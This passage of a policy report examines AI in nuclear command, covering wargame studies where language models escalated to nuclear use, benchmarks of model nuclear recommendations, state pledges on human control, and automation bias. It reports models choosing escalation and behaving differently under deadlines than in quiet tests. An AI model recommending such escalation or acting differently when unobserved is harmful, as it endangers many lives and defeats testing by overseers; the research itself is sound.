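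Two of the three times that a model reached all-out nuclear war were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. The accident rule turned both into all-out war. A model or a human leader who escalates close to all-out war, intending to stop there, leaves very little room for error.

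### Why the models escalated

The rules of Payne's simulation may have rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory. It gained more when the difference in severity was larger, and a large enough lead won the game. The models also played assigned roles, one of which was a dramatic, unpredictable leader with a high tolerance for risk. Gemini was partly following its character description when it called its unpredictability a tool. In addition, the models faced no real consequences if their simulated countries were destroyed.

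*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) comes closest to replicating Payne's study. League and Dawson gave language models a border dispute between two nuclear states. Payne had models choose their moves from a list, but League and Dawson let them set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The crisis ended without war, though there were nuclear demonstrations. Giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons did not change this. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

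They suspect that the goal caused the escalation, which is consistent with the scoring in Payne's game. But they ran each version only a few times and changed both the goals and the way moves were chosen from Payne's setup, so they can't tell which change mattered. They propose running one model a few hundred times to separate the two effects.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Language models learn from published writing, and published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, so a model trained on the public texts would learn the threats but not the doubts. Both explanations could be true, since a goal such as winning a border dispute may bring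 out the habits a model learned in training.

The largest test so far found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

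These figures are closer to Payne's than they look. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice independently had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The rest of the gap may come from the scoring, the deadlines and how each side reacted to the other's moves.

Seemingly small details also changed the answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when the question added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

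The models in Payne's games fought for territory over many turns, while the people in Schneider and colleagues' second scenario wrote one plan, with no opponent and no score. The difference between the models' 95% and the people's 9% therefore does not show that models are ten times as dangerous as people. Payne cites better evidence from a direct comparison, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. However, those models are older, and the game did not include nuclear weapons.

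### From choosing a strategy to applying a trigger

The models in these games were told there was a crisis and had to choose a response. An autonomous submarine would have to determine whether a war had begun and then apply a prewritten rule. The games therefore provide almost no evidence about how often it would fire by mistake. They are more relevant to what happens after such a launch, when the attacked government might ask an AI system what the launch means and how to respond. A leader who told the system to protect the country's position might get more aggressive advice than one who asked how to prevent a war.

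The results would apply more directly if a state let a language model, rather than a fixed trigger, decide whether to launch. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines would then be a serious warning, because a bomber running out of fuel or a submarine about to be sunk also has a deadline. Engineers who tested the model only on quiet patrols might never see how it behaved when time was short.

Inconsistent answers would also matter because, unlike ten submarines with the same fixed rule, ten copies of a language model might respond differently to the same evidence, and only one would have to fire to start a war. If each independently had a 2% chance of firing in a particular crisis, the chance of at least one firing would be about 18%.

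## What governments have promised and what the promises cover

Since 2022 the American, British, French and Chinese governments have all promised that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Whether a promise forbids a submarine that fires by itself depends on its exact words, even if human control seems to rule one out. For example, a president might sign an order in peacetime for an uncrewed submarine to launch if it detects nuclear explosions and then receives no messages from home for a week. The president could argue that a person had made the decision and that the software would only carry it out.

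### From the first pledges to the Shenzhen meeting

The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Having a human in the loop usually means that the machine cannot act until a person approves, whereas with a human "on the loop" it acts unless somebody stops it.

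Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise the same year, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three countries promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* reports that Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, then invited Russia and China, the only other nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, to make a similar statement.

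President Xi and President Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. This is narrower than the 2022 wording because it mentions only the decision. Two months earlier, a summit in Seoul on military AI had produced a non-binding blueprint that also included human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, lists France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States among the states that endorsed the blueprint.

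The defence act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The provision sets no penalty and withholds no money. In 2023, some members of Congress proposed a stricter bill that would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapon that launched nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control", but it did not pass during that Congress.

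Presidents Trump and Xi took up the subject again in 2026. In September their governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

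### Nine nuclear states, and no vote in favour

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. In it, the Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

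The vote on the text was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record. Six of the nine opponents listed in the UN's meeting summary have nuclear weapons. China, India and Pakistan, which also have them, abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, calls it unsurprising that no nuclear state supported the text.

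| State | Public position on human control | Vote in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pledges in 2022 and 2024, and a statement of policy in law | Against |
| Britain | Pledge in 2022 | Against |
| France | Pledge in 2022 | Against |
| Russia | Accounts differ | Against |
| China | Joint statement with the United States in 2024 | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the Seoul blueprint in 2024 | Abstained |
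| India | No official pledge known | Abstained |
| Israel | No official pledge known | Against |
| North Korea | No official pledge known, and a law on "automatic" retaliation | Against |

Russia's position is the hardest to establish. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists Russia among five states that have affirmed the principle. For Russia, however, Su and colleagues cite Western studies of Russian experts' views. Those studies find broad support for leaving nuclear decisions to people, but the experts' views do not commit the Russian government.

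In India the discussion is also unofficial. Retired officers have called for human oversight, and a 2023 article urged the government to declare that AI would never launch India's nuclear weapons on its own. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, which makes it awkward for Israeli leaders to promise anything about them.

The American, British and French votes look inconsistent because the Assembly had noted those governments' own promises with approval. The most likely explanation is that the resolution covers much more than launch decisions. It also covers warning and communications, and invites governments to report on how they apply their policies. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American complaint that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to centralised global control of the technology. The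 same worry may have influenced the vote on nuclear command. The votes therefore suggest that the three governments prefer promises they can interpret for themselves, but are poor evidence that they want machines to launch weapons.

No other international forum has produced anything stricter. The 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. In November, countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed only to hold more talks, after opposition from the United States, Russia and others, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear states boycotted the meeting, according to Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026).

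### An order signed in advance

A government that wanted the uncrewed submarine could argue that the president consulted advisers, chose the conditions for launch and signed the order. On this view, the software only checks whether those conditions have been met, much as a missile's guidance system checks its position, and does not decide whether the country should retaliate.

This defence is weakest where it treats the check as routine. Somebody has to judge whether the conditions have "clearly" arisen, as under Eisenhower's instructions, and that judgement may decide whether millions of people die. A soldier who lays a landmine also decides in advance that it should explode under an enemy, but cannot control who steps on it.

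| Text | Wording that matters | Would it forbid the submarine? |
|---|---|---|
| American posture review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decision | Probably |
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in the same actions | Probably |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control over "the decision" | Unclear |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | "Positive human actions" to carry out the decision | Probably, if the software counts as AI |
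| UN resolution, 2025 | Human "control and oversight" of command systems | Probably |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | A human "involved" in any major operation | Unclear |

"Executing" is the most useful word in the 2022 promises because firing the missiles is critical to executing a president's decision. A human would therefore have to take part in the firing, and an uncrewed submarine has nobody aboard to do so. The wording would still allow Britain's letters of last resort, because a captain opens the letter and the crew carries out its instructions.

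The wording that Biden and Xi used makes it harder to distinguish the letter from the submarine, because in both cases a leader decides in advance what will happen later. If a prime minister's letter counts as human control over the decision, a president's signed order to a machine might count too. Bessent's phrase about a human "being involved" allows the same reading, since the president was involved when signing the order. Bessent also said that AI should not be "autonomous" for major military actions, which would exclude the submarine, but a remark in an interview is a weak basis for choosing between the two phrases.

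Even the 2022 wording leaves room for interpretation. Steering a ballistic missile is critical to carrying out a decision to launch it, but nobody steers the missile after launch, so governments must already be leaving some critical actions out. Su and colleagues found that states broadly agree on human control but have yet to define which actions need it, and that each country may have its own idea of what it means. One government might take it to mean approving each launch, and another to mean being able to stop a machine that is already acting. A submarine that fired on its own after losing contact with headquarters would meet neither definition, unless the government argued that its chance to cancel the order before the submarine sailed was enough.

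The fiscal 2025 act deals with the use of artificial intelligence, and the 2024 statement with AI in the military field, so both may leave out simpler systems. A submarine could use a timer, a radio receiver and a short list of if-then rules. Its makers could call this ordinary automation, the kind Horowitz and colleagues expected states to prefer for nuclear work. The UN resolution avoids this gap because it covers all nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence".

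In 2021, the United States' commission on AI recommended a pledge that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". That wording would also allow a submarine to launch on its own, since the president who signs the order in advance is a human being authorising nuclear use. A stricter pledge would specify when the human has to act. For example, governments could promise that no nuclear weapon will be launched unless a person who is free to refuse gives or carries out the order after the attack it answers. This would permit letters of last resort and human predelegation but forbid a submarine that launches on its own, whether or not its software counted as AI.

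None of these texts would stop a determined government. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, a new administration can replace a posture review, and presidents can abandon a joint statement. Their main value is political. Officers and officials can cite a pledge when they object to a proposal, and a government that has made one would find it embarrassing to announce an autonomous submarine.

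### What leaders might accept

Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders would do. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches by itself but have not formally renounced one. A government loses nothing by disavowing a system it never wanted, and little by disavowing one it is building in secret.

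Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments suggest that a government might gain some bargaining power by announcing automatic retaliation. Most nuclear states have offered reassurance instead, perhaps because they see little to gain from the threat. But a leader who wanted a self-launching submarine only as insurance against a surprise attack could reassure everybody and keep it secret, as Soviet leaders did with Perimeter.

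Senior officers have been more open about where they do want AI. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball published by the Arms Control Association, quotes two heads of US Strategic Command. One said in 2024 that advanced AI would "improve our deterrence posture". That officer's successor said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's work because it helps staff interpret large amounts of data. Neither asked for a machine that could launch, and the air force's stated preference for a crew aboard the B-21 is consistent with this, though it is now several years old.

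American planners have also proposed other remedies. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could expose missile submarines. The report recommended adding land-based missiles that can be moved by road. These would be expensive and might also be hard to hide, but nobody would have to give up control of the launch decision.

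Leaders usually want to decide for themselves whether to launch nuclear weapons, and this is probably the main obstacle to a submarine that could launch on its own. The obstacle is smaller than it first appears, because a leader left dead or unable to communicate by an attack on the leadership would have no control left to lose. A living leader would lose control if the submarine launched because a transmitter had broken, or if the leader wanted to stop fighting and could not reach it. Leaders who believed their engineers' promises about false alarms might think they were giving up very little.

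Distrust of officers can make a leader want a machine, but it can also be a reason to avoid one, because a few programmers and technicians would control whether the submarine fired. The leader would be much less able to judge their work than a general's. A dictator who replaces commanders every year could not easily replace the only engineers who understood the launch software.

Time pressure is a better reason to automate attack warnings than to automate a submarine. In May 2025, India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres with BrahMos cruise missiles. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the government had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile had a nuclear warhead. No leader can hold a useful discussion in that time, so Pakistan has a strong reason to want faster analysis. But if Pakistan had a submarine at sea with nuclear missiles,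 it would not need to fire within those 45 seconds.

Most leaders would probably reject autonomous launch in peacetime. They would be most tempted by it if they expected an attack on themselves, distrusted their officers and doubted that an order would reach the submarines. By then it would be too late to design the software, so the temptation matters most if a navy has already built the launch mode as a precaution and needs only permission to switch it on.

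### When people approve whatever the machine reports

Keeping a person in the loop is of little use if that person always accepts the computer's suggestions. Su and colleagues warn that operators may come to mistake these suggestions for their own judgement. Automation bias also includes overlooking a problem because the computer has not flagged it.

The two fatal Patriot shootings of 2003 show how this happens. In March a Patriot battery near the Iraqi border with Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to trust the system. Some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace.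 If they had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. In April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after its system falsely reported a ballistic missile.

The operators believed a missile was coming at them, and they had almost no time and nothing else to check the computer against, so it would be too simple to blame them for being gullible. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the battery had been better connected or the rules had favoured waiting.

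A more recent case involves intelligence rather than a weapon. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts a CNN report of 18 September 2026. During the war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because it believed the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and the intelligence was "entirely false". Military aircraft were already in the air before anybody discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had "almost started a war" between the United States and China.

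Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but CNN did not establish how the analyst had used AI or how the error came to light, and analysts made bad assessments long before AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the experiment on hacking nuclear command and once worked as an air force intelligence officer, told Keating that AI makes it "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" while hiding where the data came from. The case does show that a false AI-assisted report can pass through several levels of people and set forces in motion, and that those forces can still stop if the last step takes long enough for somebody to notice the error.

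The worked example gives a rough idea of how much the crew's scepticism matters. Ten uncrewed submarines had about a 10% chance of at least one false launch in 30 years. Suppose each submarine instead had a crew that received the same false alerts and decided whether to fire. If crews rejected nine false alerts in ten, the chance of a false launch would fall to about 1%. If they rejected only one in 20, it would stay close to 10%, and the crew would have made almost no difference. (The rejection rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for a nuclear crew.)

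A submarine crew would usually have far more time than the Patriot operators, but less outside information. To check the computer, the officers would need their own sources, such as a separate radio receiver and the raw recordings behind each alert. They would also need practice with false alerts, because a crew that has seen the computer give the right answer for 20 years has learned to trust it and may be unprepared when it is wrong.

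Human approval may also come too late to matter. If AI has helped to draft the war plans, rank the targets and interpret the warning, a president may approve a choice that software has largely shaped. Kimball warns that greater speed could weaken human oversight of the plans as well as of the final decision. A president might likewise sign a conditional order relying on an AI system's estimate that the submarine would almost never fire by mistake, which would be very hard to check.

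### Reviews, safeguards and inspections

*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the American campaign group the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes that every nuclear state conduct regular, independent reviews of how its weapons could go off by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority. The group argues that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough, because AI is already entering intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, which all affect what a leader believes in a crisis. Reviewers would also have to question old assumptions, such as the belief that engineers can test a system thoroughly before anyone relies on it.

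An early fail-safe review, by an American commission in 1991, led to coded devices on submarine missiles. A government can conduct such a review without negotiating with anybody and can keep the results secret from its enemies, so the review does little to reassure them. The governments most tempted by autonomous launch are also unlikely to invite independent critics to inspect their nuclear forces. A review is therefore most likely to help a cautious state avoid a mistake, such as a software upgrade that gradually turns a crew's decision into a formality.

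Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states should turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". For submarines, one safeguard could be a launch circuit that two people must complete by hand and that has no connection to the alert software. Another would be to keep unlocking codes off uncrewed vessels, so that their software could not fire by itself. Britain could not keep such codes off its crewed submarines without giving up the letters of last resort, but it could promise never to put codes on an uncrewed one.

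Other governments would want proof, but they could not rely on inspecting software. They would have a better chance of checking whether a vessel has a crew. Satellites can photograph a submarine in port, and inspectors could look for living quarters, hatches and the two-person controls. A treaty that allowed nuclear weapons only on crewed submarines and aircraft would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on certain kinds of code.

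Such a treaty would still have gaps. Inspectors could not easily tell whether an uncrewed submarine at sea carried nuclear or conventional weapons. A state could also keep a crew on the submarine but let the software bypass them, as Perimeter bypassed the crews in the missile silos. Negotiators would have to distinguish platforms from delivery vehicles, because Russia would be unlikely to sign a text that outlawed Poseidon. The United States and Russia also have no inspection system to build on. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic forces, stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

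Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons than about traditional arms control. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could remain useful for years even if AI changes every few months. Autonomous submarines are a good candidate for an early ban because no state is known to have one and none would have to dismantle anything. However, a state that believed it might need them later would still have a reason to refuse.
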